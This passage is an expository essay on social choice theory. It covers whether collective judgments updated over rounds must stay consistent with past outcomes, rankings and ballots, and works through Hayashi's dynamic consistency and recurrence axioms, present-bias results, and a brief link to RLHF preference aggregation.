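# Consistency of collective judgments that are updated over rounds, and whether earlier ones should bind later ones

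## What is being kept consistent, and what can be carried over from the past

The consistency of collective judgments over time is a problem in social choice theory, which studies how a group can combine its members' views or welfare into a collective decision. List's *Social Choice Theory* counts votes, preferences, judgments and welfare among the things a group may combine. In the textbook case, people vote once, a rule combines the ballots, and an option wins. But many groups judge the same matter repeatedly, in rounds. A health service ranks treatments every year, a court reopens a settlement, and a company that trains an AI system keeps asking people which of two answers they prefer. By the second round, the first decision has left some people better off and others worse off, and the earlier verdict and ballots are on record. The problem is whether the new judgment has to fit with those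 outcomes, that verdict or those ballots.

### Ranking options for a whole group

Suppose a village with two inhabitants, Anna and Ben, can afford one building project. The numbers show how well each of them would fare.

| Project | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 4 | 4 |
| Road | 9 | 1 |
| School | 4 | 3 |

A social welfare ordering ranks these projects for the village as a whole. It is complete, meaning it ranks every pair of projects (ties allowed), and transitive, meaning that if the well ranks above the road and the road above the school, the well ranks above the school.

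The numbers in the table are utilities. Takashi Hayashi's *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (2015), the main source for the theory of consistent updating, assumes that utilities can be compared between people. If the road replaces the well, Anna gains 5 and Ben loses 3, and this assumption lets us say that her gain is larger than his loss. This is a strong assumption, because a ballot normally shows only the order in which a voter ranks the options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out any voting method that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, starts from such rankings alone. Comparable utilities offer a way around the theorem, but someone has to measure them.

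The Pareto principle is the least controversial condition on a social ranking. It requires society to rank one option at least as high as another if everyone is at least as well off under it. Anna is equally well off with the well or the school, and Ben is better off with the well, so the well must rank at least as high as the school. In Hayashi's version, the well must rank strictly higher, because one person gains and nobody loses. The principle doesn't determine how to rank the well against the road, because choosing either one over the other makes one person better off and the other worse off.

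Welfare weights, the factors by which each person's utility is multiplied in the social ranking, can settle such cases. With weights of one half each, the road scores 5 and the well 4. If Ben's weight rises to three quarters and Anna's falls to one quarter, the road drops to 3 and the well stays at 4. Even with equal weights, a village could prefer the well because the well gives both inhabitants the same utility. Economists call this preference inequality aversion.

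Discounting accounts for time by giving later utility less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 10 counts as 10 today, 9 if it comes next year and 8.1 the year after. Adding up a person's discounted utilities gives one number for a stream of good and bad years, and a social welfare ordering can then rank streams just as it ranked the well and the road.

### History and dynamic consistency

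Once the options are streams, part of each stream eventually lies in the past. Hayashi defines the history at any date as the list of utilities each person has received in every earlier period. He allows a separate social ranking for each possible history, so a village may rank future projects differently if Anna has had ten good years than if Ben has.

Dynamic consistency ties these rankings together. Take two plans that share the same next step and differ only afterwards. The ranking of the two plans before that step must agree with the ranking of what remains once the step lies behind. In symbols:

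$$(u_t, r) \succsim_{h} (u_t, r') \iff r \succsim_{(h,\,u_t)} r'$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $u_t$ is the list of utilities people receive in the next period, and $r$ and $r'$ are two possible continuations. $\succsim$ means "ranks at least as high as", and its subscript shows which history the ranking depends on. On the right-hand side, $u_t$ is part of the history rather than the plan.

A council violates dynamic consistency if it lays foundations intending to build a school on them rather than a clinic, learns nothing new afterwards, and then ranks the clinic higher. Hayashi regards the condition as necessary because nobody could rely on the judgments of a group that reversed itself in this way.

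The condition also gives a way to derive later rankings. An earlier working paper, *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (Hayashi, 2011), gives an example with two possible outcomes in the first period, a and b, and two in the second, x and y. Society initially ranks the combinations from best to worst: a then x, b then y, b then x, a then y. If a occurs, x must rank above y, because "a then x" initially ranked above "a then y". If b occurs, y must rank above x for the same reason. Projection means deriving the later ranking from the initial one by holding fixed what has already happened.

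A process can therefore rank x above y after one history and below it after another, and still be dynamically consistent. Dynamic consistency amounts to using the same ranking every time when the ranking is also forward-looking, meaning that it depends on neither history nor the date. Most economic analysis assumes forward-looking rankings, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. Miyagishima (2023) observes that most studies of dynamic choice use rules that are independent of history, and that such rules can suit an individual's decisions but not necessarily the evaluation of a society.

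### The Ant and the Grasshopper

Hayashi's main illustration of why the past might matter is a fable attributed to Aesop. In an ancient version, an ant who has stored grain all summer laughs at a starving cicada who spent it singing, and sends him away. In Disney's retelling, the ants carry the half-frozen grasshopper indoors and feed him soup, and their Queen lets him stay and play his fiddle.

Hayashi models the story in two periods, summer and winter. Ant and Grasshopper each start with two units of food and a way of storing it. Ant eats one unit in summer and saves the other, while Grasshopper eats both of his, so the only unit left in winter is Ant's. The two endings correspond to two ways of allocating that unit.

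| Winter decision | Ant (summer, winter) | Grasshopper (summer, winter) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant keeps the unit | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| They split it equally | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

In winter the equal split looks fair, since there is one unit of food for two hungry animals. But if society ranks that split higher in winter, dynamic consistency implies that it must also have ranked the bottom row of the table above the top row in summer, with summer consumption held at one unit for Ant and two for Grasshopper. The bottom row gives Ant 1.5 units over the two periods and Grasshopper 2.5, although both began with the same amount and differed only in that Ant saved. Hayashi calls this "unfair in any sense" from the summer standpoint.

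That is too strong. It is convincing if fairness concerns units of food, or if both animals knew what winter would be like and chose accordingly. But if the half unit keeps Grasshopper alive and deprives Ant of only a little comfort, someone who adds up utilities could favour the split even in summer. Grasshopper may also have misjudged the winter, which Hayashi treats separately as a difference in beliefs. The fable shows only that anyone who would have thought the split unfair in summer cannot favour it in winter and remain dynamically consistent.

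Letting Ant keep everything is also awkward, for a different reason. A forward-looking observer who arrives in winter sees one unit of food and two claimants, and has no obvious reason to give it all to one of them. Hayashi's 2011 paper considers two possible reasons, but both depend on the past. The first is that Ant may care more about eating in winter than Grasshopper does, but the evidence for this is that Ant gave up food in summer. The second is that an equal split may be inequitable because Grasshopper has eaten more overall, but that total includes food eaten in summer. Hayashi excludes the possibility that Ant might share in the hope of a return favour, because he is looking for an ethical reason rather than a prudent one.

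### Outcomes, rankings and ballots

"The past" covers several things in this story, and arguments about whether it should count often slide from one to another.

Past outcomes are what each person received. For example, Grasshopper ate two units last summer and Ant ate one. These facts make up the history in Hayashi's formula, which contains only utilities. Taking past outcomes into account means asking whether someone who has already done well should have a weaker claim now.

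Past rankings are the group's earlier decisions. For example, the animals may have agreed in summer that each would live on whatever he had saved. Following that agreement in winter is different from considering who has eaten what, and Hayashi is scathing about a society whose only reason is the earlier decision: "Grasshopper, you should die. Why? Because we decided that before." He objects that such a society isn't thinking in the present, since any group can achieve dynamic consistency by mechanically projecting its first ranking. He therefore adds the recurrence condition, which requires an axiom that holds before a consistent update to hold after it too.

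A group can also carry over past ballots, which record what people said they wanted. Assuming both animals foresaw the winter, Ant preferred (1, 1) to (2, 0) in summer and Grasshopper preferred the reverse. The group can keep these ballots and count them again without treating its original decision as binding. It might use a different voting rule this time, or decide that a preference stated in July is weak evidence of what someone wants in January.

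A court that awards compensation can draw on past outcomes, and on something like past ballots, even when it has no earlier verdict to follow. Hayashi describes a judge who works out what one party owes the other by tracing the history of their dispute, including what could have happened and what the parties had found agreeable.

### When a changed ranking is not an inconsistent one

A group can reverse its ranking of two options and still be consistent. Suppose a council is choosing between an outdoor concert, worth 10 if the weather is dry and nothing if it rains, and an indoor concert, worth 6 in any weather. With a 20 per cent chance of rain, the outdoor concert has an expected value of 8, so the council chooses it. It then rains, and the council moves the concert indoors. Even before the rain, the council would have valued the plan "outdoors if dry, indoors if wet" at 9.2, more than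 "outdoors whatever happens". Hayashi's version of dynamic consistency for new information compares plans that differ only in what they prescribe for the event that then occurs. On that comparison the council is consistent, because it prefers an indoor concert on a rainy day both before and after it learns that it will rain.

New ballots can also reverse a result without anything having gone wrong. Suppose 60 people vote and option A beats option B by 35 to 25. Twenty more people then vote, 4 for A and 16 for B, so B now leads 41 to 39. Nobody has changed their mind and the counting rule is the same. Hayashi's condition does not apply here because it is defined for a fixed set of individuals, with the same utilities evaluated at each date.

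Almost any group caught reversing itself can claim, truthfully or not, to have learned something. Telling an update from a contradiction requires knowing the information and ballots used to produce the earlier ranking, but groups often keep only the result.

### Preference data and reward models

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train language models on human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which record which of two or more AI outputs a person judged better, and use them to fit a reward model that scores outputs. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

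A typical item of preference data contains a prompt, two answers, and somebody's choice between them. The chosen answer may be wrong, but less so than the other. Lambert says a typical contract for such data runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Developers want comparisons between outputs of their current models, because different models write differently, so a new round usually brings new answers to compare as well as new judgments. Developers now also use judgments made by AI systems, and Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

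The usual way of turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 75 out of 100 people prefer A to B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the best-fitting difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit as well as scores of 11.1 and 10, because only the difference matters. A score of 5 from one round's reward model therefore cannot be compared with a score of 5 from another's without a common reference point.

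The Bradley-Terry model gives the same answer whether 75 people firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are wavering and each picks A three times in four. In the first case, it treats the votes of a minority with a different view as noise. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that research on RLHF has concentrated almost entirely on predicting judgments of new outputs and has paid little attention to how to combine the judgments of people who disagree.

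Dai and Fleisig suggest reading the reward model as a kind of voting rule, which takes in people's comparisons and returns the population's assessment of any output. Standard voting theory assumes a fixed set of voters who each rank every candidate. Here, each evaluator sees only a small sample of the possible outputs, the evaluators may not represent the wider population, and there is no guarantee about which evaluator will compare which outputs. Still, the reading makes it fairly clear that one training round can pass on its comparisons, which are past ballots, and its reward model, which is a past ranking. Preference data does not include past outcomes in Hayashi's sense, meaning how well each person has fared under earlier versions of the system.

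## What follows if society is consistent but ignores the past

A person who discounts the future at a constant rate can ignore the past all their life without ever reversing a decision, but a group usually can't, even when each of its members can.

### Two people with different patience

Suppose Anna and Ben have to choose one of two plans together. The early plan gives each of them a utility of 10 in year 1, and the late plan gives each of them 14 in year 2. Anna's yearly discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. A utility of 14 a year later is therefore worth 12.6 to Anna and 7 to Ben, so Anna always favours the late plan and Ben always favours the early one. Society gives each of them a weight of one half and adds up their weighted discounted utilities.

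| Seen from | Early plan | Late plan | Society chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | ½ × (0.9 + 0.5) × 10 = 7.0 | ½ × (0.81 + 0.25) × 14 = 7.42 | Late |
| Year 1 | 10 | ½ × (0.9 + 0.5) × 14 = 9.8 | Early |

Society plans to wait and then doesn't, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind and the weights are the same. This violates dynamic consistency. The decision reverses because Ben's stake grows faster than Anna's. Seen from year 0, Anna gains 2.34 from waiting and Ben loses only 1.5, because he discounts both plans so heavily. By year 1, Anna's gain has grown to 2.6, but Ben's loss has doubled to 3.

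Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that adding up people's valuations with fixed weights always produces this pattern when people value each year's outcome alike but discount it differently. They call the pattern present bias, meaning that society is less patient about near rewards than about distant ones. In the example, society's discount factor is 0.7 between this year and next, 0.757 over the following year, and about 0.9 between years 10 and 11, by which point Ben's preferences hardly count.

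If people's discount factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, society would multiply a utility t years away by 1/(1 + t). Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to model impulsive individuals. A researcher who fits a single set of preferences to a whole population could therefore find a bias that none of its members has.

### What the theorems prove

*The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber, 2011) shows that there is little scope for avoiding the reversal by using a rule other than adding up with fixed weights. If a social ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, is dynamically consistent and doesn't depend on history, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, which must themselves be additive. If the ranking is also independent of the date, everyone must share one constant discount factor. Zuber thinks real people are unlikely to meet these conditions.

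Jackson and Yariv study a group that chooses one stream of consumption for all its members, such as a household budget. They assume that each member discounts at a constant rate, and that the group strictly prefers one stream to another whenever every member does. They find that if no two members share a discount factor, a consistent and forward-looking group must copy the preferences of a single member. Social choice theorists call this member a dictator, whether or not she has seized power. Different groups can have different dictators.

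This condition allows a dictator because it requires a strict social preference only when everyone agrees. Under Hayashi's stricter Pareto principle, society cannot simply copy the dictator, because it must also follow the other members' preference for one stream when the dictator is indifferent. The only remaining possibility is a shared discount factor.

The proof starts from a society that uses the same ranking at every date. Dynamic consistency then implies stationarity, which means that putting the same first year in front of two streams never changes how society ranks them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that a stationary ranking, given some technical conditions, must take the form

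$$V(c) = \sum_t \delta^t u(c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the outcome in year $t$, $u$ is society's utility for one year's outcome, and $\delta$ is society's discount factor. The formula has room for only one $\delta$, so Anna's 0.9 and Ben's 0.5 have to become a single number.

A compromise of 0.7 looks natural, but we can test it on two streams covering this year, next year and the year after. In each stream, Anna and Ben get the same utility as each other.

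| | Discount factor | Stream 20, 20, 20 | Stream 24.7, 6, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.5 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| Society | 0.7 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| Anna | 0.9 | 54.2 | 54.4 |

Anna and Ben both prefer the second stream, but society prefers the first. The second stream moves some utility forward from the middle year, which suits Ben, and some back, which suits Anna. For a society halfway between them, the two gains together are slightly smaller than the loss.

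Jackson and Yariv construct a pair of streams like this for any social discount factor that differs from everyone's. Society must therefore discount exactly as Anna does or exactly as Ben does, and a similar construction shows that it must also adopt that person's utility for each year's outcome. The first construction requires at least three years. Over two years, the compromise of 0.7 would pass, because Anna and Ben could disagree only about how much utility to trade between one year and the next.

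If Anna and Ben had the same discount factor, society could use it and average their utilities for each year. When their factors differ, society also has trouble with ordinary trade. Suppose each of them owns one unit of food this year and one next year, and a unit eaten gives one unit of utility. If Anna gives Ben 0.7 units now for his one unit next year, each gains 0.2 by their own estimate. Hayashi observes that a consistent, forward-looking society cannot accommodate such trades, because it must judge each year's outcome in the same way. Similar impossibility results hold under uncertainty, where they arise from differing beliefs.

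### Equal lifetimes

A problem remains even when people are equally patient. Suppose Anna and Ben discount the future at the same rate, though discounting is left out of the sums below. Society wants their total utilities over two years to be equal. In the second year, it can give them 5 each, or give Anna 2 and Ben 8.

| First year (Anna, Ben) | Totals if the second year is (5, 5) | Totals if the second year is (2, 8) |
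|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | (13, 7) | (10, 10) |
| (2, 8) | (7, 13) | (4, 16) |

Choosing (2, 8) makes lifetimes more equal if Anna had the better first year, while (5, 5) does so if Ben did. A forward-looking society ignores the first year, so it must rank the two options the same way in both cases. Dynamic consistency requires the same ranking at the beginning, so society must have favoured the less equal pair of lifetimes in at least one case. It can avoid this only by treating (5, 5) and (2, 8) as equally good, since each adds up to 10, but then it gives no weight to whether lifetimes are equal.

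Equalizing each year separately doesn't require any memory, but it violates the Pareto principle. A year of (8, 2) followed by a year of (2, 8) gives each person 10 in total, while two years of (4.9, 4.9) give each person 9.8. Both people prefer the uneven years, but a society that cared strongly about equality within each year would choose the even ones.

One of Hayashi's reasons for rejecting forward-looking social rankings is that they exclude equal lifetimes. This won't trouble a convinced utilitarian, who wanted to add up utilities anyway, but it matters to anyone who thinks people are owed something for past hardship.

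### Voting runs into cycles

Instead of scoring streams, a group could vote on them two at a time. Jackson and Yariv give an example in which three voters differ only in patience, yet the one in the middle doesn't decide the outcome. The version below uses round numbers and extreme discount factors to keep the sums simple.

| Voter's discount factor | A: 10, 10, 10 | B: 11, 4, 16 | C: 12, 4, 13 |
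|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

The voters with factors 0 and 1 prefer B to A, those with factors 0 and 0.5 prefer C to B, and those with factors 0.5 and 1 prefer A to C. Each stream loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences are not transitive and don't form a social welfare ordering.

Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces such cycles whenever there are at least three voters, no majority shares a discount factor, and the set of available streams is rich enough. Majority voting passes their test of consistency over time, since each voter's comparison of two streams stays the same when both move into the future, but a group with a cycle still has no best stream to stick to.

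### People choosing for a group

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment on how people choose for others, published as *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty participants in a laboratory at UCLA each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After every round, a computer paired the participants at random and gave each a place in the group that the other had chosen for, so each participant's choices affected only someone else's pay. Participants earned $39 on average from their partners' choices, plus $5 for turning up.

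The researchers imposed a discount factor on each group member by converting payoffs from later periods into cash at a lower rate. Participants didn't have to wait for later payoffs, so their own impatience didn't affect the results. They usually saw the converted amounts, which spared them the arithmetic. In control sessions that showed the original payoff streams and discount factors, participants chose in much the same way.

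One pair of choices involved an impatient member with a discount factor of 0.2, a patient one with 0.9, and a third who received 80 in every case.

| Option | Impatient member | Patient member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

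Participants chose between the first two options and, separately, between the last two. Someone who adds up the payoffs takes the 105 in the first choice and the 160 in the second. More than a third of participants made both of these choices. Over all the choices of this kind, 75 per cent of participants were present-biased and only one of the sixty was consistent. The rest leaned the other way or showed no clear pattern. Jackson and Yariv calculate that the probability of random choice producing this many present-biased participants is around 10⁻²⁸.

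Just under a third of participants in the experiment behaved like pure utilitarians. The others also gave some weight to how evenly the payoffs were spread, which a utilitarian total doesn't reflect, though most of them gave it only a little.

### Consistency without time invariance

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the mathematics but dispute the conclusion that a group that listens to more than one member must be inconsistent. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of "time consistency" combines stationarity with time invariance, which requires society to rank future streams the same way at every date. Millner and Heal use "time consistency" for what Hayashi calls dynamic consistency, which differs from both stationarity and time invariance.

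| Property | What has to agree, in Anna and Ben's case |
|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | The ranking of the early and late plans in year 0, and the ranking of the same two plans in year 1 |
| Stationarity | The ranking in year 0 of "10 now or 14 in a year", and the ranking in year 0 of "10 in a year or 14 in two years" |
| Time invariance | The ranking of "10 now or 14 in a year" in year 0, and the ranking of "10 now or 14 in a year" in year 1 |

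Any two of these properties imply the third, an observation Millner and Heal credit to Halevy. Anna and Ben's society isn't stationary. In year 0 it ranks 10 now above 14 in one year, by 10 to 9.8, but ranks 14 in two years above 10 in one year, by 7.42 to 7.0. It can therefore have either of the other two properties, but not both.

With weights fixed at one half each, society is time-invariant and breaks its plan in year 1. Suppose instead that each year society multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, then rescales the weights to add up to one. In year 1, Anna's weight is then 0.643 and Ben's is 0.357. The late plan scores 14 × (0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5), or about 10.6, against 10 for the early plan, so society waits, as it had planned.

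This seems hard on Ben, whose weight has fallen below 0.3 per cent by year 10, bringing society close to having the dictator that Jackson and Yariv predicted. Millner and Heal interpret the same numbers differently. Society can leave the weights at one half and measure each person's lifetime utility from year 0, discounting each year back to that date. The future rankings are identical. On this reading, Ben's weight hasn't changed, and his later years count for little because he discounted them heavily in year 0. It is less clear whether that discounting should still bind him, since by year 10 he cares about year 10 as much as Anna does.

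Drifting weights also solve only part of the problem. In Millner and Heal's formula, the weights depend on how much time has passed, not on what Anna and Ben received in the meantime. This is enough to handle differences in patience, but not to make their lifetimes equally good, because society can't make up for a bad year without taking into account who had it.

### Whether evidence can decide

Millner and Heal argue that individual choices cannot show whether a society should be consistent or time-invariant. Someone who discounts at a constant rate is both, so her behaviour fits either requirement. Her choices also don't reveal whether her welfare at 70 consists only of what lies ahead or includes the life she has already had, because that life is the same whatever she chooses next and so doesn't affect how she ranks her options. Choosing between the two properties for a society is therefore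 an ethical decision.

How groups actually behave is an empirical question. Millner and Heal criticize the laboratory experiment because each participant made one-off choices between fixed streams. Preferring 105 to 160 now, and the reverse when both come later, violates stationarity but doesn't show that anyone would abandon a plan. To test that, an experimenter would have to let a participant choose a stream, pay out its first period to the group, and then ask the participant to choose again between what remained. Their criticism seems right, so the finding that one participant in sixty was consistent is weak evidence about dynamic consistency.

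Millner and Heal also reinterpret a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. Adams and colleagues rejected the model in which a household has one discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which the members discount differently and their weights change over time. They took this as evidence that differences in patience make households inconsistent. Millner and Heal take it as evidence that households are often consistent and don't ignore the past.

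Millner and Heal's ethical argument rests on a story about twins. Ada and Bertha, who are equally rich, inherit a fortune from a distant cousin at 60, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner sees two women with equal claims and unequal savings, so she takes some of Bertha's money and gives it to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, although they report no survey. The case resembles the Ant and the Grasshopper, except that neither twin is starving, which makes it easier to side with the saver.

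The story also has an obvious starting date, which many groups lack, and the drifting weights depend on that date. If Anna and Ben had first met in year 1 and started with equal weights, the same rule would have required them to take the 10 at once. A village that has existed for centuries could choose almost any year as its year 0, and the choice would change whose preferences count most today.

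Millner and Heal think time invariance is more plausible as a description of successive generations. They imagine a country that finds enough oil to last for many generations, where some citizens care a lot about their descendants and others very little. Each generation decides how much to extract by weighing the opinions of the people then alive, and it has no particular reason to adopt the weights its grandparents reached. They predict that if every generation contains the same mix of opinions, the country will keep planning to save more oil later and then not doing it, though they don't recommend this.

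## The recurrence condition

The oil-rich country could stop breaking its plans if every later generation projected its ranking from the first generation's. But projection works for any initial ranking, however odd, so dynamic consistency alone doesn't rule any of them out.

### The cake eater

Hayashi illustrates the problem with a person deciding how quickly to eat a cake. On day 1 she wants a double portion that day and equal portions from then on. On every later day she wants equal portions. Suppose the cake has six slices and must last five days.

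| Slices per day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her plan on day 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Her plan on day 2 | (2 eaten) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Her plan on day 2 if she wants a double portion again | (2 eaten) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

She carries out her original plan in full, yet Hayashi calls her preferences "totally unnatural and absurd". Her only reason for the double portion on day 1 was that day 1 was "today", and the same reason applies on day 2. If she acts on it, as in the bottom row, she breaks her plan. If she doesn't, she can't explain why she made an exception for day 1. She could avoid both problems by wanting equal portions from the start, which comes to 1.2 slices a day.

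Her preferences are "absurd" only if she favors day 1 merely because she was deciding then. If day 1 was her birthday, she can still agree on day 2 that birthdays deserve a double portion, and her preferences look sensible.

Groups that rely on projection can be in the same position, as when they tell the Grasshopper to starve "because we decided that before". Hayashi compares his case with repaying a debt. A borrower has practical reasons to repay, since he might otherwise be punished or be unable to borrow again. Hayashi also wants repayment to be justifiable by a fresh assessment of everyone's welfare when the debt falls due. He sets aside the view that keeping a promise is good in itself, regardless of its effect on welfare.

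### A test for axioms

Hayashi's remedy is to restrict the axioms from which a group builds its rankings. He calls an axiom intra-profile if it concerns one ranking at a time, and inter-profile if it links rankings made at different times or after different histories. The Pareto principle is intra-profile, because we can check whether a village's summer ranking satisfies it without knowing how the village will rank anything in winter. Dynamic consistency is inter-profile, and so is the requirement that past utilities make no difference.

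Recurrence under consistent updating is a test for axioms that concern one ranking. Hayashi defines an axiom $A$ as recurrent if, in every dynamically consistent process,

$$A \text{ holds for } \succsim_{h} \;\Longrightarrow\; A \text{ holds for } \succsim_{(h,\,u_t)}$$

for every history $h$ and every list $u_t$ of utilities that people might receive next. In words, if the ranking before a round satisfies the axiom, the ranking after it does too, whatever happened in the round. An axiom that passes for one round passes for all later ones, since we can repeat the step. An axiom fails if a single consistent process breaks it.

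Hayashi calls recurrence a "meta axiom" because it applies to axioms rather than to rankings. Whether an axiom satisfies recurrence does not depend on whether it is attractive. For example, "Society ranks options exactly as Anna does" satisfies recurrence, because Anna's past utility adds the same amount to both options in every comparison she makes.

Forward-looking societies meet the condition automatically. If a society uses the same ranking at every date, any axiom that holds today also holds tomorrow, so economists who assumed such rankings did not need to state recurrence separately. Hayashi's condition is weaker than assuming a fixed ranking because it lets the ranking change with history, as long as the principles behind it continue to hold.

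The recurrence condition also helps the Grasshopper less than the complaint about projection might suggest. Under dynamic consistency, the winter ranking is still the projection of the summer one. For a given summer ranking and history, he gets the same verdict with or without recurrence, so he may still starve. The condition only limits which principles the animals may use in summer, so that they can still appeal to them in winter when they explain the verdict.

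### One axiom that passes and two that fail

Suppose Anna and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.5. This year Anna receives a utility of 0 and Ben receives 4. Each person's lifetime total is this year's utility plus half their future total, which is measured from next year. Society ranks options only by the smaller of the two lifetime totals.

The top row of the table compares two possible futures for Anna and Ben. The other rows change both futures in the same way. Each arrow leads from the future totals to the lifetime totals.

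| Change | First option | Second option | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) → (1.5, 4) | (1, 1) → (0.5, 4.5) | First |
| Add 10 for each person | (13, 10) → (6.5, 9) | (11, 11) → (5.5, 9.5) | First |
| Swap the names | (0, 3) → (0, 5.5) | (1, 1) → (0.5, 4.5) | Second |
| Multiply by 10 | (30, 0) → (15, 4) | (10, 10) → (5, 9) | Second |

Shift covariance requires that adding the same amount to everyone's total never changes a ranking. The ranking of futures satisfies it here because adding 10 to each future adds 5 to each lifetime total, and equal additions don't change the ranking of lifetimes. The general proof uses the same idea, where $U$ and $V$ are two lists of future totals, $u$ is the list of this year's utilities, $\beta$ is the common discount factor and $c$ is the amount added to each person's future.

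1. Suppose that after this year society ranks $U$ at least as high as $V$.
2. By dynamic consistency, it ranked $u + \beta U$ at least as high as $u + \beta V$ at the start of the year.
3. Shift covariance held at the start of the year, so we can add $\beta c$ to everyone's total on both sides. This gives $u + \beta(U + c)$ and $u + \beta(V + c)$, in the same order.
4. By dynamic consistency again, society ranks $U + c$ at least as high as $V + c$ after the year.

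Anonymity requires that swapping people's names in both options never changes a ranking. The smallest-total rule satisfies this at the start of the year, because the smaller of two lifetime totals is the same whoever has it. Once Ben has his 4, however, the rule's ranking depends on who gets the 3, because giving it to Anna raises the smaller total, while giving it to Ben leaves her with nothing.

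Homogeneity requires that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number never changes a ranking. The rule also satisfies this at the start. But later, multiplying future utilities by 10 leaves past utilities unchanged, so Ben's past lead of 4 is large compared with future utilities of 3 and 1 but small compared with 30 and 10.

The smallest-total rule violates Hayashi's strict Pareto principle because it treats (1, 2) and (1, 3) as equally good, but the counterexample doesn't depend on this violation. If society breaks ties by comparing the larger totals, it satisfies the principle and every row of the table stays the same.

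A society that adds the two totals with equal weights avoids this problem. It prefers the first option in all four rows, because Ben's 4 appears on both sides and cancels out. So anonymity and homogeneity can both hold at every date in some consistent societies. They fail the test because the test covers all consistent societies, including those that care about equal lifetimes.

### Hayashi's list

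These results are for the axioms Hayashi considers when outcomes are certain. The axioms all apply to people's discounted totals, so they assume that each person has one settled view of her whole future and that society need not resolve disagreements between her younger and older selves.

| Axiom | What it requires | Recurrent? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The ranking is complete and transitive | Yes |
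| Pareto | A gain for someone and a loss for nobody is an improvement | Yes |
| Continuity | The ranking has no sudden jumps as utilities change slightly | Yes |
| Inequality aversion | If two options are equally good, any mixture of their utilities is at least as good | Yes |
| Separability | People who fare the same under both options don't affect the choice between them | Yes |
| Shift covariance | Adding the same amount for everyone changes nothing | Yes, if everyone has the same discount factor |
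| Anonymity | Swapping names changes nothing | No |
| Homogeneity | Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number changes nothing | No |

Together, the six recurrent axioms leave only two families of formulas for the social ranking.

The qualification about discount factors matters. Suppose Anna's discount factor is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and neither received anything this year. Future totals of (10, 8) then give lifetime totals of (9, 4), while (4, 16) gives (3.6, 8), so the smallest-total rule favours (10, 8). Adding 10 to everyone's future total raises Anna's lifetime total by 9 but Ben's by only 5. The lifetime totals become (18, 9) and (12.6, 13), and the rule now favours the second option.

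Hayashi replaces shift covariance in this case with a weaker axiom, general shift covariance. It requires only that there be some positive amount for each person such that adding those amounts, or any common multiple of them, never changes the ranking. Here 10 for Anna and 18 for Ben work, since each adds 9 to a lifetime total. The weaker axiom is recurrent, but the amounts have to change every year. After ten years, Ben's would have to be about 357 times Anna's, which is hard to call treating them alike.

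Homogeneity could be weakened in the same way. In the earlier example, Ben's 4 this year is worth as much as 8 in his future total. If we credit him with that 8 before multiplying, the two futures become (3, 8) and (1, 9), and multiplying both by 10 no longer reverses their ranking. An axiom requiring only that some such credits exist would be recurrent, though the credits would change with history.

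A principle can therefore pass or fail depending on how loosely we state it. Hayashi's 2011 draft distinguishes the "form of thinking", which has to persist, from particular weights and priorities, which may vary. The published article keeps this distinction but provides no general method for drawing it. The results are precise once someone has written down an axiom, but they don't determine which version of a moral idea the axiom should express.

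### Earlier versions of the idea

Hayashi credits an informal version of the condition to Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), which defends using lotteries to allocate goods that can't be divided. The economist Peter Diamond had argued that tossing a coin between two people with equal claims is fairer than giving the good to one of them. But if a coin toss is better than giving the good to Anna, it seems that society should toss again as soon as Anna wins, and never hand over the good.

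Epstein and Segal reply that after the toss the two no longer have equal claims, because Ben has had his chance. Their example adds two units of money to the one unit of health. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and a person gets a utility of 2 from one unit of money and 3 from both. Society judges plans by the product of the two people's utilities, so its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money.

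Suppose Anna wins the toss. If society now uses the original formula again, sharing the money equally scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving it all to Ben scores 10 × 3 = 30, so society abandons its plan. A consistent update changes the formula to

$$W^* = u_A u_B + 12u_A + 2u_B$$

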